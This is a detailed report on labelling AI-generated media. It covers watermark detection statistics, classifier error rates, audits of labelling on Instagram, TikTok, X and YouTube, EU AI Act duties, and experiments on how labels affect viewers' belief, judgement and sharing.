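Developers can measure how often unmarked pictures get high watermark scores. They run the decoder on a collection of N unmarked pictures and compare a new picture's score with the scores in the collection. If m of the unmarked pictures score at least as high, the estimated chance of such a score without a watermark is (m + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 pictures in the collection, the lowest possible estimate is one in 1,000, so a claim of one in a million needs at least 999,999. Developers can run the same test against marked pictures, and the system can decline to answer when a score is too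 ambiguous to keep both false detections and missed watermarks within their limits. OpenAI's public checking tool also gives no verdict when it finds no mark, because the file may have lost one.

### Why text is harder

A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In one common scheme, a secret key splits the candidates into two groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one group. Anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured groups. If unmarked text draws half its words from them, a 200-word passage would reach a 60% share by chance about 0.3% of the time, and a 20-word passage about 25% of the time.

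Short posts and comments are close to impossible to mark reliably. *VOW* (2026) notes that schemes that hide a cryptographic message often need hundreds of words or parts of words. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security and safety threats in generative AI, also rates the two-group scheme as fragile when text is reworded.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports a test of the text version of SynthID. On ordinary prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the model's random starting number did, so companies cannot easily argue that marking makes the writing worse. On computer code, detection was close to chance, because the watermark depends on the model's choice of words and code often leaves only one sensible next word. The EU's exclusion of source code from the marking duty is sensible for this reason. OpenAI added SynthID to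 images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and in October it began extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

### The toolmaker's own log

A developer can also keep a record of everything its tool produces and compare suspicious files with it. Storing full copies would be expensive, so the developer stores a fingerprint of each file, a compact numerical summary of how it looks or sounds. An altered file no longer matches the hash in its C2PA manifest, but its fingerprint stays nearly the same if the edits are small. YouTube's Content ID system uses similar fingerprints to find copyrighted material. This method doesn't rely on anything added to the file, so the developer can identify a generated picture even after its metadata and watermark are gone.

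A match shows only that the tool once produced something very similar, and false matches become more common as the log grows. If an unrelated picture had a one-in-a-billion chance of resembling any given entry, a search of ten billion entries would return about ten false matches. Developers can reduce both the cost and the errors by deleting old entries, but then they can't recognise older files. Young and colleagues think a person should review possible matches, and they see fingerprints as a tool for investigators, not a basis for public labels. Gowal and colleagues suggest using the log as a second check on watermarks. An image would count as Google's only if it had the right mark and resembled something in the log, which would defeat most forgeries.

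### How many tools mark their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 (38%). Tools that ran on their own company's model were far more likely to mark their output than the rest.

| Type of tool | Tools tested | Tools that marked at least some images |
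|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney | 10 | 8 |
| App pays for access to models, such as Canva | 15 | 6 |
| Free model or app hosted on the website Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Many of the marks were weak. Twelve of the 19 tools used metadata, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used an invisible watermark. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Nine of the 50 tools put a visible notice on their images, but five of these let users remove it, in some cases by paying. The study may have missed marks that companies neither disclose nor let outsiders read, so 19 of 50 (38%) is a minimum.

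The results for popular tools were better in September 2026. Of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made for their upload test, 11 had signed C2PA metadata, including both files from Grok, although xAI has not signed the EU's code of practice. Four had only unsigned metadata, and the two from the video company Luma had only a visible logo. The files came from ten well-known tools, whereas many of the 50 tools in the earlier study were obscure phone apps, so the better results do not show that marking has become common across the market. Only four of the 17 files had an invisible watermark that public tools could find. Eleven others relied, as far as an outsider could tell, only on metadata, which platforms often strip. Both studies were done before 2 December 2026, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to older tools.

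### Why free models escape

The EU's marking duty does not cover bare models, so it falls to whoever builds an app. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose free image models power many of the apps in the 50-tool study, use an openly available watermarking program with some of their models. The watermark is usually added in a separate step after the model has made the picture, and many app builders leave that step out. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many apps that ran on these companies' models. Only three of the 40 apps and websites they chose through Google and Apple's App Store had a provider based in an EU country, so a regulator would usually have to pursue a small company abroad.

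When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there is no app provider to pursue and no log for an investigator to search. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that developers should build the watermark into the model itself, so that people would have to work to remove it rather than just not add it. This would catch careless users, but Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open models to carry no marks.

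An AI system can also make a picture without an image model, by writing code that another program turns into a chart, a diagram or an animation. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this route leaves different evidence from direct image generation, even if the results look alike. Such a picture would not carry a watermark that a company applies only to the output of its image model.

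### Classifiers

When a file has no mark, a classifier is often the only way left to check whether it was generated. Developers train the classifier on many genuine and generated files until it picks up statistical differences between them. It then gives each new file a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a file counts as generated. A lower threshold catches more generated files but also flags more genuine ones. The result is an estimate, and it usually cannot show who made the file or with what tool.

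The accuracy of detectors depends heavily on the conditions. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators, provided nobody has tried to fool them. They also cite research in which more than 30% of the flags raised by off-the-shelf image detectors on difficult tests were wrong. Generated audio is harder to detect because voices, languages and recording quality vary so much.

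Detectors lose the most accuracy on media that is only partly generated and on output from unfamiliar generators. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an analysis of the first ten months of China's labelling rules, cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully generated images but 55% when AI had changed only part of a genuine one. Detectors trained on one generator can lose up to 40 percentage points on newer ones. The weakness on partly altered images is serious because phones now apply AI to ordinary photographs and more and more media is partly real and partly generated.

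People can also alter a file specifically to fool detection software. Young and colleagues cite attacks that cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In one of Microsoft's experiments, training the detector on such altered files reduced the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2%. But this training protects only against the kinds of attack the developers thought to include. Better detectors also carry a risk, because a confident mistake can do more harm when people trust the detector more.

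### 130 million videos a day

Small error rates produce large numbers of mistakes on a big platform. People upload more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. Suppose that 10% are generated, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos. Each day it would miss 1.3 million of the 13 million generated videos and wrongly flag 1.17 million of the 117 million genuine ones, so about one flag in 11 would be wrong.

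Only the 130 million is a published figure. The 10%, 90% and 1% are assumptions, and the table below shows how much the results depend on them.

| Share generated | Share of those caught | Genuine videos wrongly flagged | Generated videos missed per day | Genuine videos flagged per day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 1.3 million | 1.17 million | 9% |
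| 1% | 90% | 1% | 130,000 | 1.29 million | 52% |
| 10% | 55% | 1% | 5.85 million | 1.17 million | 14% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.1% | 3.9 million | 117,000 | 1% |

The second row uses the same classifier as the first, but most of its flags are wrong because generated videos are rarer. To judge how far to trust a flag, a platform therefore needs to know roughly how common generated videos are, as well as the detector's accuracy. The last row uses a stricter threshold, which spares most honest creators from false flags but misses three times as many generated videos.

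A watermark check would wrongly flag far fewer genuine videos than the classifier. Under the coin-flip formula, the 28-of-32 rule would flag about 1,100 of the 117 million. However, it would find only the generated videos that still had a readable mark, so it could not replace the classifier.

Human review cannot correct errors on this scale. In the first row, the classifier flags 12.87 million videos a day. If each took one minute to review, the job would require about 27,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would never see the 1.3 million videos the classifier had missed. Artists in China already complain that platforms wrongly mark their work as AI. YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This makes mistakes easy to correct, but it also lets someone who has posted a deepfake remove the label.

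## How much generated media platforms label

A mark in a file helps viewers only if the platform reads it and puts a label on the post. Platforms publish little about how often this happens, so most figures come from outsiders, who either upload generated files or look for generated posts and check them for labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues did both in August and September 2026 on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled most of the files the researchers uploaded, but only a third of the deepfakes found in searches on subjects such as war and politics had a label.

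### Seventeen files on four platforms

The upload test used nine images and eight videos, which ten AI tools had made when asked for a "hyperrealistic" picture or clip of a person walking down the street. On 21 September, the researchers posted all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos to YouTube, for 59 uploads in total. They used an empty account with standard settings and counted only the labels that platforms added automatically.

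| Platform | Uploads | Labelled after 24 hours | Labelled among files with signed C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) | 28 of 38 |

Platforms labelled 74% of the uploads that had signed C2PA metadata and 38% of the rest. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but both failed to label some files that carried it. TikTok labelled Adobe's video but not its image. X labelled everything from Grok (its own AI tool), Google, OpenAI and Runway, but nothing from Adobe or from CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's owner. Only Google's files got a label on every platform.

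A likely reason for this patchiness is that toolmakers use different versions of the same standard. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, noted in March 2026 that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and that the image-sharing site Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. A platform that supports the standard may therefore recognise only some companies' files.

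Instagram also labelled an image from the tool Luma, and YouTube labelled a video from it. Luma's files had only a visible logo, so the two platforms must have some other way of recognising generated media. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 but has not explained how it works.

Seven of the 36 labels, six on Instagram and one on YouTube, seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. If so, someone scrolling past would have seen a label on 29 of the 59 uploads (49%). Instagram's rate would fall from 82% to 47%, putting it behind TikTok at 59%.

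These percentages are rough. With 17 files per platform, a single upload changes a platform's rate by about six points. The files also all came from one prompt, and one account posted them within a short time.

### What survives a download

Most of the toolmakers' marks were missing from the downloaded copies, but some copies carried a new label added by the platform. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file, in both ordinary metadata and C2PA form. YouTube did so for some videos.

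When someone saves a labelled video from TikTok and posts it on Instagram, the file carries a mark that Instagram can read, even if the toolmaker's mark is gone. A clip saved from X usually carries no readable mark. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines, as Sekwenz summarises them, recommend that a label stay on a post when others share it on the same platform. This protects less than TikTok's method, because it does not help once a copy moves to another platform.

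### Deepfakes already in circulation

To study posts by real users, the researchers ran the same 20 searches on each platform at the end of August. Fifteen of the search words related to risks that large platforms must reduce under EU law, such as "migrants", "police" and "explosion". The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", related to AI. After the team dropped duplicates, older posts and posts with several images, 10,722 posts remained. Three researchers then judged a random subsample of 500, 125 from each platform.

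Of the 43 deepfakes from the risk-related searches, 14 (33%) carried a label. Rates for single platforms run from about 20% to 50%, but each is based on about 11 deepfakes, too few to rank the platforms. The combined rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 47%. That interval assumes a random sample of deepfakes, which keyword searches do not provide.

Labels were much more common on posts from the AI-related searches. Creators who tag a post "madewithai" may be more willing to tick the platform's box and less likely to have stripped the marks from the file. The tag may also help the platform's software. Across both kinds of search, 58% of the posts the researchers classed as AI-generated or 3D-rendered had a platform label or a visible notice in the picture. The same 500 posts can be cited for or against labelling, depending on whether one uses the 58% or the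 33% figure. The lower figure is more relevant to deception because it leaves out posts whose creators had already tagged them as AI.

Notices inside the picture add little to that figure. The researchers found them on 31 of the 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts, and 14 of those had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers would not recognise. Only one of the creators of the 43 risk-related deepfakes mentioned AI in the caption.

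Judging what counts as a deepfake adds further uncertainty. Two people coded each of the last 450 posts, and their agreement on the main questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.59 and 0.69. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, so these scores are moderate to good. The coders settled every disagreement by discussion.

The coders probably missed some convincing fakes, and it is unclear whether counting them would raise or lower the labelling rate. Five posts had a platform's AI label but no clear signs of AI. If all five were deepfakes from the risk-related searches, the rate would rise to 19 of 48, or 40%. Counting fakes that both the coders and the platforms missed would lower it.

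The same five posts give some indication of how often content is wrongly labelled, which the audits were not designed to measure. Of the 500 posts, there were 323 that the coders did not class as generated, and at most five of these (1.5%) had an AI label. In this sample, platforms left labels off generated posts far more often than they added them to genuine ones.

A count of labels also leaves out deepfakes that a platform took down before anyone searched for them. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, one deepfake had disappeared from Instagram and three from TikTok. Either the platform or the person who posted them could have removed them. X had age-restricted four, all of them sexual. Most of the 75 deepfakes, including those from the AI-related searches, were still up.

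### Whose labels the 33% includes

*Drowning in AI Slop* found official AI labels on a third of the deepfakes it studied. The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the term used in the body, "platform-based", fits the methods better. The researchers counted any official AI label on a post, including one that appeared because the creator had used the platform's labelling tool, but not captions or notices in the picture. On X and YouTube, they could not reliably tell creators' labels from automatic ones.

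The platforms themselves probably detected less than 33% of the deepfakes, because creators had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok across the full set of posts. If creators also added 40% of the labels on the 14 labelled deepfakes, the platforms would have caught about eight of the 43, or one in five. This is only an illustration, since people who post fake war footage may be less willing than other creators to declare it.

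| Platform | Posts with an AI label, AI-related searches | Posts with an AI label, risk-related searches | Labels visible without a click | Labels that creators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 18% | 1% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 82% | Unknown |

The first two columns of figures cover all 10,722 posts. They are not labelling rates, because nobody knows how many of those posts were generated. X's 1% could mean that X labels very little generated media or that its search results contained little of it. The table does show that two in five labels on Instagram are visible only to people who open the description.

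Newer posts carried labels more often than older ones. The rise was sharpest for YouTube videos uploaded between July and September 2026, soon after the new detection system arrived. The trend could reflect better detection, more generated media or greater honesty among creators.

### The platforms' own rules

All four platforms let creators label their own posts, but they differ on when creators must do so and on where the label goes.

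| Platform | What creators must declare | Where labels appear |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images | On the post, or only in its description |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that are AI-generated or significantly edited | On the post |
| X | Nothing, although X bans some kinds of synthetic media | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | On the post, or only in its description |

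Instagram makes a large exception for images. A creator can post a photorealistic fake photograph without declaring it, so viewers see a label only if Meta's software finds a mark.

TikTok's rule has a different weakness, because it accepts a caption, watermark or sticker in place of the official label. In 2025, Stanusch and colleagues criticised this because a hashtag at the end of a long description stays hidden until someone expands it. *Agentic AI Accounts*, a later study by several of the same researchers (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), suggests that few creators exploit this gap. It followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content. Of the accounts that mentioned AI in a description, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers could see it. The bigger problem was that most posts had no disclosure of any kind.

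The wording of labels varies as much as their position. Instagram's label reads "AI info", which doesn't show whether AI made the whole video or changed part of it. TikTok uses "Creator labeled as AI-generated" for creators' declarations and "Contains AI-generated media" for its own findings, so viewers can tell whether the creator or TikTok identified the AI content. X uses "Made with AI" and, for its own tool, "Made with Grok Imagine", but viewers can't open either label for more detail. YouTube sometimes names the source of the signal in the description, for example "Info from OpenAI". Instagram has also introduced an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts.

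Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms show every label on the post itself, distinguish creators' labels from automatic ones, keep marks in files and use the common EU icon. Each of the first two measures is already in use on at least one of the four platforms, and TikTok writes its labels into files, so the others would struggle to argue that these steps are not technically feasible.

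Rules vary more widely still beyond the biggest platforms. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, which describes policies as they stood between April and June 2025, only 27 of the 40 platforms said anything explicit about AI-generated content, and 18 of those dealt with disclosure or labels. Fourteen had rules or recommendations on disclosure for the people who post:

- OnlyFans and the stock-image site Pixabay required a notice on all AI-generated content.
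- Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube mainly wanted one on realistic content, because it could mislead.
- DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, which host art and writing, wanted one wherever AI had done much of the work, so that readers and buyers could tell human work apart.
- Behance and Flickr only encouraged disclosure.
- Reddit required labels on political advertisements containing AI-generated content.

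Thirteen platforms said they added labels automatically. Nine described looking for marks in the file, and five said they used classifiers or other detection software. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal if their own work had wrongly received an AI label. Only five platforms described penalties for creators who repeatedly failed to disclose, and TikTok was not among them. *Agentic AI Accounts* found that about 30% of accounts never labelled a post and only 10% labelled consistently. Most of these accounts evidently did not comply with the labelling rule, which had no stated penalty.

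### A year of audits

Earlier audits suggest that platforms have improved, although each one measured something different.

| Audit | What the researchers checked | Share labelled | What they counted as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts in TikTok search results, collected twice | 42%, then 59% | Official label or mention in the description |
| Stanusch and colleagues, August to September 2025 | About 25,000 TikTok posts from AI-content accounts | 43% | Official label or mention in the description |
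| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% | Label from the platform |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files, posted to five platforms | 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) | Label from the platform |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes from risk-related searches on four platforms | 33% | Official label from the platform or the creator |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% | Label from the platform |

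The first two audits looked only at other people's posts, so the results depended as much on creators' honesty as on the platforms' software. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels. On Instagram, three of 13 AI posts had a label. Instagram's website showed no AI labels then, but it did in August 2026. On TikTok, only 17% of posts that mixed AI imagery with real footage had a label, compared with 53% of posts made entirely with AI.

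Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, uploaded its own AI images and videos to isolate what the platforms themselves do. In October 2025, Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI products. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved. TikTok labelled about a third and YouTube about half, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The results depended partly on the device used for the upload, which suggests that some identifying marks are lost before the file reaches the platform's software.

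Instagram's labelling then seems to have improved greatly within six months. In September, it labelled all five of the files from Google, Meta and OpenAI that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted there, each with a directly visible label. The IPTC may have identified the cause of the poor result in March, when Instagram appeared to read a plain metadata field that Meta's own tools fill in but not the C2PA metadata that Google and OpenAI use. In the September test, Instagram labelled every file with C2PA metadata, so Meta had probably started to read it by then.

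TikTok's own share of the labels has also grown. On the AI-content accounts of 2025, TikTok had added about 4% of the official labels and creators had added the rest. In the 2026 sample, creators had added 37%. The two groups of posts are very different, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a shift.

YouTube's labelling was less consistent. In March it labelled everything Indicator had made with OpenAI's tools, but in September it missed the only OpenAI video in the test. The researchers had made that video in OpenAI's developer playground, so its marks may have differed from those on the earlier files. Tools and platforms both change their software, so a label that works one month can fail a few months later, and one good audit does not establish how well a platform performs.

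Most of the differences in method make direct comparison unreliable. Upload tests that use fresh files from big-name tools produce higher labelling rates than searches for deepfakes, some of which people have edited, saved and reposted. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, only 32% of the posts had an official label, and counting hashtags as labels adds about 12 percentage points. The evidence of improvement comes mainly from upload tests because there is no earlier measurement of deepfakes in risk-related searches, so it is not clear that the deepfakes most likely to deceive people carry labels more often than they did a year ago.

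### What platforms report to the EU

Platforms record their moderation decisions in an EU database that could in principle replace small audits with complete figures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only Instagram and X, of the four platforms they studied, seemed to use the database's "synthetic media" tag, and they could break down the data meaningfully only for Instagram. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.3% of Instagram's entries had the tag, and Instagram had removed or demoted the post in 99.97% of those cases.

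The "synthetic media" figures cover only what platforms choose to file under that heading. Meta's three platforms, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, account for about 98% of the 153 million entries that Sekwenz examined, but this is not evidence that 98% of generated media is on Meta's platforms. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of the entries, and almost none resulted from reports by users or specialist organisations.

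Labels are the largest gap in the database. Rijsbosch and colleagues saw no way to filter it for labelling decisions by the four platforms they studied. The summary data that Sekwenz used count only 1.4 million labels, whereas TikTok alone said in late 2025 that 1.3 billion AI-generated videos on its service carried labels. TikTok's total is worldwide and includes creators' own labels, but it is nearly a thousand times larger, which means that most labels never reach the database.

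The Digital Services Act also gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, but the data they supply this way leaves out AI labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore had to collect posts by automated browsing and extract the labels from page code and metadata. Platforms could use their own records to accurately count at least the labels they apply, whereas outsiders can count labels only on the few thousand posts they collect.

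## What a label changes for the person who sees it

Researchers test labels by randomly assigning people to see the same material with or without one and comparing their answers. These experiments measure whether people recognise that AI made the material, whether they believe its claim, whether it influences their judgement and whether they want to share it. Labels work best at helping people recognise AI-made material. They reduce belief a little, and their effect on influence and sharing depends heavily on the label's wording and the material.

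### Recognising that AI made it

People usually accept what a label tells them about origin. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about a public policy. Of the readers told that an AI model had written it, 94.6% believed this, while only 31% of those told nothing about the author thought it was AI-written.

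A label's design makes little difference to whether people recognise that AI was used. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All ten led participants to think that AI had generated or edited the content, but participants trusted some designs more than others.

Warnings do not convince everyone that a deepfake video is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which some participants read, before watching, that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Of these participants, 69%, 82% and 60% respectively said the video was fake. More of those who said so gave something in the video, such as a visual defect, as their reason than gave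 the warning. If viewers rely more on what they see than on the warning, warnings may convince fewer of them as the defects disappear.

### Believing the claim

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on images. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had one of several labels below the image, and others had none. Participants then did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

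Taken together, labels of all kinds reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. A fall of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 42nd percentile. The plain "AI-generated" label in the first experiment reduced belief by less, 0.14 standard deviations.

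In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU whether the claims in 24 posts were true. Participants correctly rejected false claims that came with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The gap is small, partly because most people doubted these posts even without a label.

The best sample for text labels comes from a British survey of 3,861 adults in mid-2024, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Its panel recruits from randomly chosen addresses, while most studies of labels use volunteers from online panels, so its results are more likely to hold for the whole population. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence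 saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, which is 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy.

The label had less effect on participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The reported figures imply a fall of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI-written news seem more normal.

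Other results for text conflict. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, in which the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. Gallegos and colleagues found no change in accuracy ratings. The Debrief reported an experiment with just over 400 people in which an AI label made scientific misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so.

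Differences in wording may explain part of this. Gallegos and colleagues removed factual errors from their text and attributed it to an "expert AI model", which makes the source sound more credible. A label can lower belief only if readers treat AI authorship as a reason for doubt, and they have less reason to doubt a careful argument that seems to come from an expert system.

### Being influenced by it

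People can know a video is fake and still let it affect their judgement. In the first two experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, a video showed an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which background noise hid the incriminating words. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

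| What participants saw (second experiment) | Average guilt rating | Share who thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Video with the confession hidden by noise | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake confession, no warning | 2.14 | 87% |
| Deepfake confession, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 63% |
| Deepfake confession, warning that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 47% |

The specific warning removed about 60% of the video's effect. Even among people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake, the average rating was 0.43, well above that of the control group. A third experiment used a video in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. The specific warning cut the share of people who believed the confession because of the video from 88% to 56%.

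These experiments were small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and their results may have another explanation. John Carter does not exist, and the video was almost the only evidence about him. Participants may have judged his guilt as they would a film character's, by what happens in the story, even if they knew it was invented. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British people each. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who were warned still thought him guiltier than those who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, some people were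 also told that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, this information and the warning only halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning removes one explanation without supplying another. Nobody else in the story was a likelier driver, so people fell back on the accusation. This suggests that a label that also states what really happened would work better than one that reads only "fake". The researchers also expect warnings to work better when a video clearly contradicts what people already know about a famous person, which would protect a head of state more than a local councillor. However, fame may not fully protect politicians. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a two-country experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even though viewers found the videos far less believable than genuine articles.

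Labeling written arguments as AI-generated made no measurable difference to how much they persuaded readers. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, the messages moved support for a policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by 0.1 points between readers who saw an AI label and those who saw none, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The label could therefore have reduced the messages' effect by about a fifth at most. Wang and colleagues likewise found that labels did not change support for universal basic income.

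This is not necessarily a failure, because a reader can check whether an argument makes sense whoever wrote it, and the facts in these messages were correct. A video of a confession is different because its value as evidence depends entirely on whether the confession happened. A viewer who keeps relying on it after learning that it is fake makes a mistake the label was meant to prevent.

### Wanting to share it

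A plain AI label does little to stop people sharing a misleading image. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by −0.04 standard deviations in the first and −0.07 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced sharing. One called the content "artificial", one called it "manipulated" and one referred to a check by independent fact-checkers.

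People share posts because the posts are funny, shocking or useful for an argument, so they may still share one they believe slightly less. However, Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label on headlines made people less willing to share them. Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect for policy messages. On this evidence, a platform that wants fewer people to see a deceptive image should recommend it less often rather than rely on an origin label. A later section covers whether the people who make labelled posts also lose likes and income.

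### Stating the origin or the risk

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels that describe how content was made from labels that say it may mislead. Their second experiment tested both kinds and combinations of them. In the table below, the figures for the combined labels are theirs, and those for the single labels are inferred from the averages they report.

| What the label said | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
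|---|---|
| The image was edited or digitally altered | −0.17 |
| The image could mislead people | −0.21 |
| AI generated the image | −0.23 |
| Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |

The combined labels had the largest effects, but these were smaller than the separate labels' effects added together, which would be −0.44 for "AI-generated" and "could mislead". Participants probably drew much the same conclusion from either message. They said that every label, including those that mentioned only AI, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true.

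An origin label cannot establish whether a story is true, because true and false stories can both be illustrated with either generated pictures or genuine photographs. The label's wording still matters. Epstein and colleagues, whose study Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, found that people took "AI generated" as a description of origin but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" as signs of an intention to mislead.

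A warning about risk suits misleading posts better than a statement of origin does, but it is much harder to apply. Software can read a watermark and establish that a particular tool made an image, but the watermark doesn't show whether the caption is false, so someone has to check. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires only a statement of origin, which can work at scale because nobody has to settle what is true. However, such a label changes belief only a little and sharing hardly at all.

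Origin labels also often fail to show how much AI contributed. Helberger and colleagues report that a general "AI-generated" notice leads people to assume that AI made everything, even when a person wrote a text and AI only edited it. Altay and Gilardi trace the distrust of labelled headlines to the same assumption. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that the original had been wrongly applied to their pictures. The new wording avoids a false claim because it is less specific.

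More detailed labels do not always increase trust. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which long notices about a newsroom's use of AI led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their interest in subscribing, although they had asked for detail. In the study itself, 15 viewers could see which parts of an image AI had altered and how honestly its creator had disclosed AI use before. They valued this information, but even when they approved of the disclosure, they did not always trust what the picture showed.

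### What people infer from a missing label

When some posts carry labels, viewers may conclude that unlabeled posts are genuine (the implied authenticity effect). Researchers had already seen a similar effect with fact-checking, where warnings on some false stories made stories without warnings seem more accurate.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to detect it. Each participant saw equal numbers of true and false claims, half with AI images and half with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, and a second saw a correct label on every AI image. In the last group, one in three AI images had no label and one in three human-made images was wrongly labelled as AI. The table below estimates how often a typical participant judged a typical post correctly. The estimates are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, so they may be off by a point or two.

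| Claim and image | No labels in use | Every AI image labelled | A third of images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Correct labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but made them more likely, by about the same amount, to accept false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Participants seem to have judged claims by the label instead of thinking harder about each post. People who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none, although this difference only just reached statistical significance.

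In the third group, the benefit for AI fakes disappeared. Four of the six false AI posts still had labels. If people rejected 88% of those, as the second group did, they must have rejected only about 76% of the two unlabelled ones, eight points lower than the rate among people who saw no labels. The calculation is rough, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that labels make people more likely to fall for unlabelled AI images.

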